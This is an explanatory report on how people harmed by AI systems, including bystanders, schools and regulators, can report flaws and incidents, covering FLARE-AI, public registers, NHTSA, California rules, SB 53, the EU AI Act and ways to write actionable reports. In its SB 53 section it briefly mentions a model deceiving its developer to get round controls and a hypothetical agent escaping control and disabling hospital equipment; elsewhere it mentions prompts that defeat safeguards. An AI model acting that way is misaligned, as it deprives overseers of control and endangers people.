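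Two other American bodies sometimes listed as AI reporting channels have an even narrower scope. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes reports of cybersecurity incidents, especially those affecting government and critical infrastructure. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, uses the 53-field form to collect reports of attacks on AI systems.

Public registers accept a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database gathers incidents that have appeared in the news, and its form had seven required fields and allowed anonymity. Readers can search its records by company or by the group harmed. The database's *Meta AI users* page, for example, lists a case from April 2025 in which Meta's app reportedly published private chats without users fully realising it. The AIAAIC Repository, developed by independent researchers, also covers controversies, so it is more likely to accept an event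 that doesn't meet stricter definitions of an incident. Its form has ten fields, fewer than the AI Incident Database's, but nine are required and reports cannot be anonymous.

An entry in a public register creates a dated record that journalists, regulators and other affected people can find later, but it does not notify the developer. Longpre and colleagues found no process at either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC for sharing reports with the companies concerned. Because the AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, a bystander whose case has not been covered may have to approach a local journalist first.

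Longpre and colleagues include the OECD's reporting framework among the twelve systems, but they note that it has no form open to the public. Some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally. Third parties can't file with the OECD's incident monitor either, because it draws on news reports, so their case can appear there only if the monitor picks it up from the news.

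### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI is also a piece of software, which Longpre and colleagues built in response to these problems. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does the report involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

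If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the ordinary process stops. Otherwise, the answers to the other two questions determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The software then shows only the fields relevant to that type. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

In the Austin school bus case, the district might have answered no to the first question because no Waymo car had hit a child. That would have produced a hazard report, although the 19 violations were incidents by Longpre and colleagues' definition. The answer matters because the software suggests recipients partly by report type and sends "realized harms" to the incident databases. A district in this position could explain the legal violations in the free text and select the databases itself.

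When the reporter has finished, FLARE-AI produces a file that people and computers can read. The reporter can download the file and send it by hand, or have the software send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the software adds that model's developer to the suggested recipients. Each recipient can convert the file to its own format. The reporter can do all this without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

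Several features should help non-users in particular. They can choose "unknown" if they can't identify the system, and they don't have to give contact details, although a developer can't reply without them. FLARE-AI's website also lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each, which may be useful even to someone who never completes the form. But Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI around general-purpose AI such as chatbots. They consulted no robotaxi companies, so a report about a robotaxi might have to be sent manually.

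No one yet knows whether FLARE-AI works better than the separate forms. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether it increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. The sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. But the researchers understood the flaws well, so their experience is weak evidence that a bystander could manage the form. There is also no measure yet of whether developers fix more of the flaws they hear about, which is the outcome that matters most to an affected third party.

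### Broad disclosure programmes and legal protection

FLARE-AI grew out of a wider argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), in which Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made three proposals for general-purpose AI. First, researchers should use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Second, developers should run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers (a "safe harbour"). Third, developers and researchers should have shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone a flaw may affect.

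Outside reports help partly because a developer's staff and contractors can't try everything that the public will, and they have an interest in the result. Outsiders also bring more kinds of expertise and can react quickly when something new appears. The argument for sharing reports more widely is that many flaws affect more than one company's systems. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, so telling only the first company leaves the rest exposed. Similarly, in software security, research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that outside disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

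The main drawback of a broad scope is the volume of reports. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood a system. Paying for every one would make this worse. This seems a good reason to limit rewards, but not to refuse reports. Google separates the two by excluding jailbreaks from its bounty while still inviting people to report them.

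A school or a bystander would gain most from the broad scope, because their complaints often involve no attacker and no security weakness. Shared infrastructure would also help, since outsiders often don't know whose model they encountered. Standard reports have drawbacks as well as benefits for these groups, because a bystander may have seen the behaviour only once, from across the road, and be unable to repeat it or record the model's version as a researcher could.

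Legal protection matters less to people who only describe what happened to them. The Austin district, for example, could film Waymo's cars without probing their software. Protection matters more when third parties test a system themselves, for instance to see whether a fix has worked. SpaceXSI prohibits "adversarial prompting" and allows people to circumvent its safeguards only if they belong to an official testing team or have written consent. Asking Grok an ordinary question about oneself should be fine, but trying fifty disguised versions of the question to get round a filter might not be.

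Existing safe harbours also have conditions that suit researchers better than public bodies. Anthropic promises not to pursue people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. It also asks them not to tell anyone else about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation. A researcher may lose little by waiting, but a school district that had agreed to such a term could be unable to warn parents or write to a regulator without the developer's permission. A third party that only wants to report harm should therefore check whether a channel has confidentiality terms before using it.

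The proposals would make it easier for outsiders to be heard, but they would not oblige a developer to answer a third party, explain its decision or restrict the system while it works on a fix. Compelling any of these generally requires a channel with legal force.

### Child sexual abuse material

Reports involving child sexual abuse material must go to the proper authorities, and nobody should attach such material to an ordinary form. In many places, possessing or sending it can be a crime, even if the person means to report it or the image is AI-generated. A teacher who screenshots such an image as evidence and uploads it to a developer may have committed an offence and distributed the image further.

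People who find child sexual abuse material should report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. They should follow that organisation's instructions on what to submit and should not make copies. This applies to prompts as well as images, since child safety experts advised Longpre and colleagues that both should go to the authorities. Some thought even a detailed written description could count as distributing illegal content.

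The ordinary channels are poorly prepared for this. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. Google's likeness form does not accept complaints from minors, and it requires the reporter to upload the image, so it is the wrong place to report a sexual image of a pupil. The child safety experts proposed that people could also send FLARE-AI a separate report without any of the material, and some wanted that report only to name the model and flag the risk. In its published design, the software instead stops such reports and refers people to the authorities. Anyone who also wants to alert the developer should first ask the authority what is safe to include.

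### Choosing a channel

Using more than one channel often makes sense, for example a developer's form to report the immediate problem and a register to keep a public record of it. The order can matter, since publishing before reporting to the developer may break the rules of a bounty programme.

| Aim | Channel to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quick correction of one answer or image | The developer's content form; for false personal information in ChatGPT, a privacy request | May leave the underlying behaviour unchanged |
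| Change in a model's general behaviour | The developer's safety mailbox | The developer may want enough detail to reproduce the problem, and may not reply |
| Several developers at once, no attacker involved | FLARE-AI | Nobody has measured its results |
| Several developers at once, flaw open to attack | CERT/CC | Limited to security vulnerabilities |
| Public record | AI Incident Database if the news has covered the event; otherwise AIAAIC | Does not notify the developer |
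| Removal of child sexual abuse material | NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation or the national equivalent | The developer may not hear of the problem |
| Change in how a robotaxi or other machine behaves | A letter to the company, with a copy to its regulator | The company may refuse, as Waymo did in Austin |

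## Legal channels that oblige someone to respond

Waymo could refuse the Austin district's requests because no law obliged it to grant them. Some American and European laws do require a response to a report from someone who never used the product, though often from a regulator rather than the company. The required response may be to answer, to remove one item, or to change how a system behaves. Affected third parties usually want a change in behaviour, which is the hardest to get because a regulator can often order it but rarely has to.

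### Complaints and petitions to NHTSA

Anyone, including a pedestrian or a school, can complain to NHTSA about a vehicle. The agency publishes complaints without personal details and looks for patterns in them, but it has no duty to answer the person who complained or to investigate. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, any interested person can also file a defect petition, which asks NHTSA to begin a proceeding on whether a vehicle has a safety defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial, but filing a petition does not entitle the petitioner to a recall.

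Complaints can lead to a change in behaviour. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. NHTSA can also act without a complaint, as it did after the media report about Waymo in Atlanta.

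Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, and they reported 927 in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 paper. Passing a school bus without hitting anything is not a crash, so the agency may learn of it only if an outsider reports it.

### Traffic citations and California's notices

An ordinary traffic citation obliges the vehicle's owner to pay or contest a fine, but it doesn't require anyone to change the software. Waymo paid its Austin tickets on time while its cars kept illegally passing buses.

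California has created a different document for driverless cars, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Police have been able to issue it since 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January as the start date, but the DMV's memo is the more direct authority.) The procedure runs as follows:

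1. An officer sees an alleged traffic violation and writes a notice with the number plate, time, place and offence, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to a company representative, or sends it to the company.
3. The company forwards it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.
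4. The DMV can ask for video and driving data. It has said that it will investigate and decide what remediation, if any, to require, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

The third step is the weak point because the regulator depends on the company to report itself. A company that misses the deadline risks its permit, but according to the Assembly's paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that the notice arrived. A city could reduce this risk by sending the DMV its own copy.

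The notice carries no set penalty. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human in the car. A notice can therefore lead to a change in behaviour, though nothing guarantees it. By June 2026 the DMV had taken action against only two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Pony.AI. California's freeway ban on Waymo came later.

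A bystander cannot issue a notice and has to persuade a police officer to do it. Even that may not work, because the rules refer to violations an officer observes, and it is unclear whether a bystander's video would count.

Local emergency officials have the much stronger power to declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. San Francisco could have used this power in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, one spent 53 minutes on hold, and the mayor finally contacted Waymo's chief executive. Companies must now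 answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

The zone lasts only as long as the incident, so it probably wouldn't help a school district that wants robotaxis kept away from its buses every morning.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

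Few events qualify. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
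- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

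Someone defamed by a chatbot can't use this channel. The Austin violations wouldn't qualify either, since nobody was hurt. A hospital might have a case if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and disabled equipment that a patient needed.

Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. It does not have to reply to members of the public, and the law does not require developers to fix anything after a report. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, but this penalty is for the failure to report, not the incident itself.

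People who report incidents will also struggle to learn what happened. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. It will contain only anonymised totals, so people may not be able to recognise the incidents they reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

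A smaller provision of SB 53 may be more useful to most outsiders. It requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a frontier model, although the developers don't have to answer.

### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act is much broader, allowing any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 85*, requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but it sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to an outcome.

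Where to send the complaint depends on the system. The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among them. National authorities handle most other cases.

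The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is the form for sending complaints to the AI Office. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national authority if they consent. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that affected individuals and public interest groups can use the form without a professional connection to the company.

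The AI Office makes firmer commitments to insiders and national authorities than to affected third parties. Insiders who use its whistleblower tool should receive confirmation within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A national authority that asks the Office to examine a suspected infringement must get an answer within four months, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. An affected person with strong evidence may therefore want to take it to the national authority and ask it to make that request. The authority can decline, and the Office's answer goes to the authority, not the person harmed.

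If a complaint leads to an investigation and the AI Office finds an infringement, it can order the company to take the measures needed to comply, and the company must then describe what it did. The Office can also fine the company, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company doesn't obey. It publishes these decisions, so the complainant can read the outcome. The company can see much of the Office's file, subject to confidentiality, so it may read what the complainant wrote.

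### What the AI Act already covers

A complaint has to allege an infringement, and many of the Act's duties do not apply yet:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Complaint right | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
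| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A loan applicant whom an algorithm has scored unfairly can therefore complain today, but can't yet rely on the most relevant rules, those for high-risk systems, because the July amendment postponed them by 16 months for such uses. Even once those rules apply, they mostly won't cover systems already on the market until the systems' design changes significantly. The Act also leaves cars, including robotaxis, almost entirely to separate vehicle legislation, so a European school district in Austin's position would probably have to complain to a vehicle regulator.

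The new ban most directly connects a report to a change in the system. It covers systems intended to make the prohibited material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification, unless they have adequate safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". Suppose a pupil's classmate has used an image generator to undress her in a photo. If the developer deletes the picture but ignores reports that the same method still works, it may be breaking the law. Its safeguards only have to be reasonable and adequate, so one prohibited image does not prove an infringement. The ban had been in force for only three days by 5 December 2026, so its effect is still unknown.

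### Serious incidents and the code of practice

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and infringements of fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

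An outsider cannot file a report under Article 73, but the reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident (or, in some cases, suspects that its system caused a death). A dated letter from the injured person could help to establish when that was. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would preserve evidence that a repair might otherwise destroy. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, but nobody has to inform the person harmed.

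This comes close to a duty to change behaviour, but it probably has no practical effect yet. The July amendment left the date for Article 73 at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies may not have to report any incidents before December 2027.

The general-purpose AI code of practice offers outsiders less. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Only companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain about breaches of those duties. Copyright is an exception. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form accepts complaints that the company has not complied with the code's copyright chapter, so a novelist might use it, though it would not help a person whom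 ChatGPT has defamed.

### Content about a person

The US Take It Down Act has the shortest deadline for removing content. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown, or someone acting for them, can make the request. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The Act does not require the platform to tell the person what it did, or the developer to change the model that made the image.

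Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, including defamation where national law prohibits it. The service must confirm receipt, make a timely decision, and tell the person what it decided and how to challenge it, though the Act doesn't set a fixed number of days. The Act doesn't order removal in every case, but a service that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability. These rules cover a defamatory chatbot answer that somebody posts on a social network, but probably not the same answer in a private chat.

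For the private chat, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more promising. People can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data about them. The company must report what it has done within one month, or within three for complex requests. If it refuses, it must explain why within the first month and tell the person they can complain to a data protection authority. That authority must tell the person its progress or the outcome within three months, or the person can go to court. OpenAI's privacy procedure sets no deadline for a reply, but OpenAI must meet the GDPR's deadlines where the law applies. Only individuals have this right, so a school could not use it to correct false statements about itself.

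It is less clear what a correction has to involve. A chatbot developer might only filter out the person's name. Data protection authorities can order a company to change how it processes data, so the GDPR can affect more than a single answer, but that again depends on the authority. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

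### Consumer products and SaferProducts.gov

SaferProducts.gov is a public database run by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). It covers household goods but not cars, so it suits an AI toy or a robot lawnmower. Its rules explicitly allow reports from people who only observe a product in use, as well as from public officials, health professionals and child care providers. If a robot mower crosses a boundary and injures a neighbour's child, the neighbour can report it.

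The report must describe the product and the harm or risk, name the maker and include contact details. Where practicable, the CPSC sends a qualifying report to the maker within five working days, and normally publishes it ten working days later. The CPSC keeps the reporter's name out of the database and gives it to the maker only with the reporter's consent. The maker can comment on the report or object that it is inaccurate, but does not have to respond.

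The report can still have legal consequences for the maker. Companies must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A maker that has received several similar reports would struggle to argue that it didn't know. The CPSC can eventually order a recall, though the person who reported cannot demand one. It is also uncertain how far the procedure covers software that doesn't come with a physical product.

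### An answer, a removal or a change

| Channel | Who can file | Time limit | Does the filer learn the outcome? | What follows from a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA complaint | Anyone | None | Only from public records | Possible investigation |
| NHTSA defect petition | Any interested person | 120 days | Yes | An answer; a recall only if the case goes further |
| California noncompliance notice | Police | 72 or 24 hours for the company to forward it | No duty to tell a bystander | Possible restrictions on the fleet |
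| California emergency zone | Local emergency officials | Two minutes | Yes, on the spot | A change, while the incident lasts |
| SB 53 report | Anyone | None | No | Possible review |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone with grounds | None | If the AI Office publishes a decision | Consideration; possible order to change the system |
| Take It Down request | The person shown, or a representative | 48 hours | No duty to tell them | Removal of the image and known identical copies |
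| Digital Services Act notice | Anyone | "Timely" | Yes | An answer, and often removal |
| GDPR correction | The person concerned | One month, or three if complex | Yes | Correction of the data, or reasons for refusing |
| SaferProducts.gov report | Consumers, observers and certain professionals | About 15 working days to publication | Can see the published report and any comment | Publication; possible recall |

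Only the emergency zone gives the filer a right to a change in behaviour, and that change is temporary. The removal laws have clearer duties, probably because compliance is easy to define when the duty is to take down a picture. Ordering a company to make its cars safe around school buses, by contrast, requires a judgement about the cause and the remedy, so legislators have left it to regulators. A person who wants both removal and a change in behaviour can file twice, for example by asking a platform to remove an intimate image and complaining to the AI Office about the system that made it.

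### Objections to giving outsiders legal channels

False reports are the most serious concern with removal laws because content may disappear before anyone checks the claim. Critics of the Take It Down Act, such as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that its 48-hour deadline is too short for proper checks and that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. The Act requires a signed request and a good-faith statement but gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the removal. The Digital Services Act has better protections. It lets posters challenge decisions on most platforms and requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send obviously unfounded notices.

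A false report to a regulator does less damage, because the regulator investigates before ordering anything. It still takes up staff time, which may be why Cal OES can choose which public reports to review. The AI Office instead discourages frivolous complaints by refusing anonymous ones, but this could also deter a tenant from complaining about an AI system their landlord uses.

To limit the burden on small firms, SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU's July amendment gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. But a bystander's injury is no less serious because the company responsible is small, and legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. The EU's approach seems the better compromise, because it reduces paperwork without restricting who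 can complain, and a complaint puts little burden on a firm until an authority pursues it.

Companies also object to answering to several regulators, which may give them conflicting instructions, as happened with robotaxis in California. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, after a series of disruptive incidents, the DMV negotiated a 50% cut in the company's fleet. Legislators have tried to reduce such overlaps. The EU gave the AI Office exclusive charge of many systems, and SB 53 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule if Cal OES has approved it. A single regulator is simpler for outsiders too, but if it doesn't act, they may have nowhere else to go. In California, the DMV was able to restrain Cruise even though another agency had just allowed it to expand.

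## Writing a report that can be acted on, and pooling reports

Much the same report works for a developer, a regulator and a public register. Even if it lacks a transcript or version number, it should contain enough detail for the company to find the event in its own records.

### What to record

The time, the place and the exact words or movements are the easiest details to forget, so it is best to write them down first. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details developers need to a free-text box. The reporter therefore has to volunteer them. Nobody has measured how much delay each missing detail causes, but an outsider can offer a substitute for each one.

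| What the developer needs | What an outsider can give instead |
|---|---|
| Model | The product's name as it appeared, and the company offering it; otherwise "unknown" |
| Version | The date and the time to the minute, with the time zone; for a vehicle, also the number plate |
| Access route | Whether the user was on a website, in an app or in another company's product |
| Location | Street, direction of travel and nearest junction; for a chatbot, the user's country |
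| The conversation | A shared link from the person who had it, or that person's recollection, marked as such |

The number plate matters because a time alone may not identify the software, as during Waymo's staged update in November 2025.

Reporters should keep the original photo or video file, since a cropped or forwarded copy may lose the time and place stored with it. When NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for video of possible traffic violations, it requested footage from at least 30 seconds before each one to at least 30 seconds after. Bystanders rarely have that much, but they should send all the footage they have. A clip that begins with a robotaxi already beside a school bus can't show whether the robotaxi stopped first, one of the points in dispute in Austin.

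The report should also state what the system ought to have done and which rule required it. Austin ISD (2025) cited one section of the Texas Transportation Code and one of the city code. For a chatbot, the rule might be the developer's usage policy. If the reporter can't find a written rule, a sentence on the expected behaviour is still useful.

Reporters can easily leave out who else the behaviour may affect. Academics consulted for FLARE-AI pointed out that a problem can be minor for each person but serious for society as a whole, so users of the software enter the two severities separately. Reporters may also forget to say whether the matter is already public or soon will be. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for setting priorities, but of the twelve systems surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask about it. A reporter can include it without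 being asked, along with the names of any other bodies that have received the report.

Any guess about the cause belongs at the end of the report, labelled as a guess. Researchers questioned whether reporters could know if training data or hidden instructions had caused a problem, especially in a closed system. A guess may still help an engineer, but it shouldn't become part of the complaint.

### Defining the behaviour

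A developer that fixes only what a complaint describes can truthfully announce a fix, so the description should cover everything the reporter would still object to. NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a good model. The agency defined the behaviour as passing a school bus while its stop arm is out, or while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or finishing, without mentioning why a car might do this. It also defined the system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", which should cover the remote assistants' part in a car's decision.

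Waymo's definition in NHTSA's recall report is narrower because it covers only violations with one particular cause. It leaves out violations like the one on 12 January 2026, when, according to the NTSB, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

To decide how broad the definition should be, a reporter can change one feature of the event at a time and ask whether the complaint would still stand. If it would stand for a different make of bus, or for a car coming from a side street, the definition should cover those cases. Passing a parked, empty bus with its lights off is legal, so the definition can exclude it.

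A report can also be too broad. "Waymo's cars are unsafe near children" gives an engineer nothing to look for and lets the company answer with general safety statistics. A reasonable check is whether two strangers watching the same clip would agree on whether it shows the reported behaviour. Engineers may prefer one cause per report, for good reasons, but they can split a complaint with several causes into separate repairs internally. The complaint should stay open until the behaviour stops.

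### Putting the test for "fixed" in the first letter

Austin ISD attached a record of the violations to its letter, which made the complaint easy to check. But it proposed a pause until Waymo could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law, and observation cannot prove that they always will. The district and the company then had no agreed way to judge the November update.

A usable test needs these parts:

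1. The behaviour, as defined above.
2. A starting point, normally the date on which the developer confirms that the change has reached every affected unit.
3. A period, or a number of occasions, long enough to mean something given how often the behaviour happened before.
4. A source for the count, such as the district's cameras, and a figure for exposure.
5. What happens after a failure.

The district might have written that it would consider the problem fixed if its cameras recorded no Waymo car passing a bus with its stop arm out for a stated number of school weeks after the rollout ended. Starting the count then would have avoided the argument over violations during the rollout. After any violation, the count would restart and the district would again ask Waymo to stay off the roads at school times. The district could also have asked Waymo for the weekly number of encounters with stopped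 buses, which the company could have estimated. NHTSA later asked how many such encounters each car had had.

A developer doesn't have to accept an outsider's test of a fix, but proposing one early is still worthwhile because neither side knows the result yet. The test also limits the reporter, who might otherwise find a new reason to reject every fix.

### A weak report and a strong one

Suppose three parents tell a primary school that Pico, an invented AI assistant inside a family calendar app, has described its kitchen as nut-free. The kitchen uses nuts. The school has never used Pico and doesn't know whose model it runs on. In a hurry, it might write:

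> Your AI is telling parents that our kitchen is nut-free. It has obviously picked this up from our old website. This is dangerous and you must correct it immediately.

The danger is real, but Pico's developer can't find the conversations from this. It could also respond by blocking the old website, or the phrase "nut-free", and close the case. Pico might then go on telling parents that the lunches are fine for a child with a peanut allergy. A stronger version takes perhaps half an hour longer:

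> We are a primary school in Leeds, UK, and do not use Pico. On 3 November, at about 18:40 UK time, a parent used Pico in the calendar app on an iPhone to ask whether our lunches were safe for a child with a nut allergy. Pico answered that our kitchen was nut-free. We attach the parent's original screenshot and a shared link. Two other parents remember similar answers on 5 and 9 November but kept no copies. We do not know the model or version. Our kitchen uses nuts, as our website has stated since 1 September. Pico should have said so or advised the parent to ask us. We are reporting any answer, in any wording or language, that states or implies our food is safe for a child with any allergy when our published information does not support it. An old web page may be the cause, but we have not checked. About 400 families could receive such an answer, and other schools may have the same problem.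 We have warned our parents and written to the calendar company, but have published nothing else. For now, we ask you to make Pico refer allergy questions about our school to us. We will consider the problem fixed when you have told us what you changed and when the change reached all users, and Pico has then answered 50 questions of our choice without repeating the problem. We will not send you the questions in advance. Pico should still be able to give our term dates. If Pico fails, we will ask you to keep the referral in place. We would like a reply by 24 November.

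The report includes the sentence about term dates because a developer could otherwise pass the test by blocking every answer that mentions the school. The 50 questions are only an illustration and could easily miss a rare error. The school has evidence only about itself, so it says that other schools may be affected but leaves them out of the test. If it found that they had received similar answers, it would have a much stronger case.

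### Aggregated individual reporting

Some problems can't be detected from a single report, however well written. For example, a loan applicant rejected by an algorithm can't tell from that one decision whether the algorithm treats similar people unfairly. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences to an administrator. The administrator combines the reports using an aggregation rule to evaluate the system, and acts if the result calls for it.

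For a bank's loan algorithm, the affected population would be everyone who applies. A non-profit could collect their reports, test whether any group suffers more than its share of harm and, if so, gather evidence for a discrimination case. This differs from a general incident database, which collects events involving many systems, and from a bug bounty, which usually deals with reports one at a time.

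The choice of administrator matters a great deal. A developer has the logs and can change the system, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body can apply legal or media pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and often depends on temporary funding. A customer, such as a hospital using software that writes up appointments, is somewhere in between. Reporting systems can also leave out third parties. The hospital study that Dai and colleagues describe collected reports from healthcare workers who used the software, so a patient whose note was wrong had no direct way to report it.

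Even when reports exist, they may also not be aggregated. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from these patterns. A bank may therefore answer a complaint and continue the practice that prompted it.

### When single reports become a pattern

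Suppose 20% of a bank's loan applicants are self-employed, but they file 35% of the reports of unfair refusals that a consumer charity collects. If they reported at the same rate as other applicants, they would file about 20%.

| Reports so far | Expected from the self-employed | Actual | Chance of at least this many if reporting rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 7 | About 1 in 12 |
| 80 | 16 | 28 | About 1 in 800 |
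| 400 | 80 | 140 | Far below 1 in a million |

After 20 reports, the excess could easily be luck. After 400, it almost certainly isn't, although the share has not changed.

This shows that self-employed applicants report more, which is not yet the same as suffering more harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a way to get from one to the other. A group can be over-represented because its members suffer more harm, because they file more reports for each harm, or both. The over-representation is the product of the two:

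share of reports ÷ share of population = relative harm × relative reports per harm

Here the left side is 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75. If the charity assumes that the self-employed file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average applicant, their relative harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, which means they suffer unfair refusals at least 40% more often than average. With 400 reports, the 35% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so a careful charity would put the minimum nearer 1.2.

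The method needs the group's share of the population, which an outsider may not have. Without it, raw counts can mislead badly. The US health department's *What is VAERS and what does it do* describes how one group of people labelled certain batches of vaccine toxic because they had the most reports. A batch of 100,000 doses will naturally get more reports than one of 3,000. Sometimes a third party already has the right figure. The Austin district, for example, could compare the share of violations involving one make of bus with that make's share of the fleet, though differences between routes might explain a gap.

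The probabilities in the table are valid only for a single check of one group chosen in advance. A charity that checks many groups after every new report will eventually find an excess by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use tests that require stronger evidence to allow for both the repeated checks and the number of groups. They applied three such tests to the sequence of US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test and on how large an excess it required.

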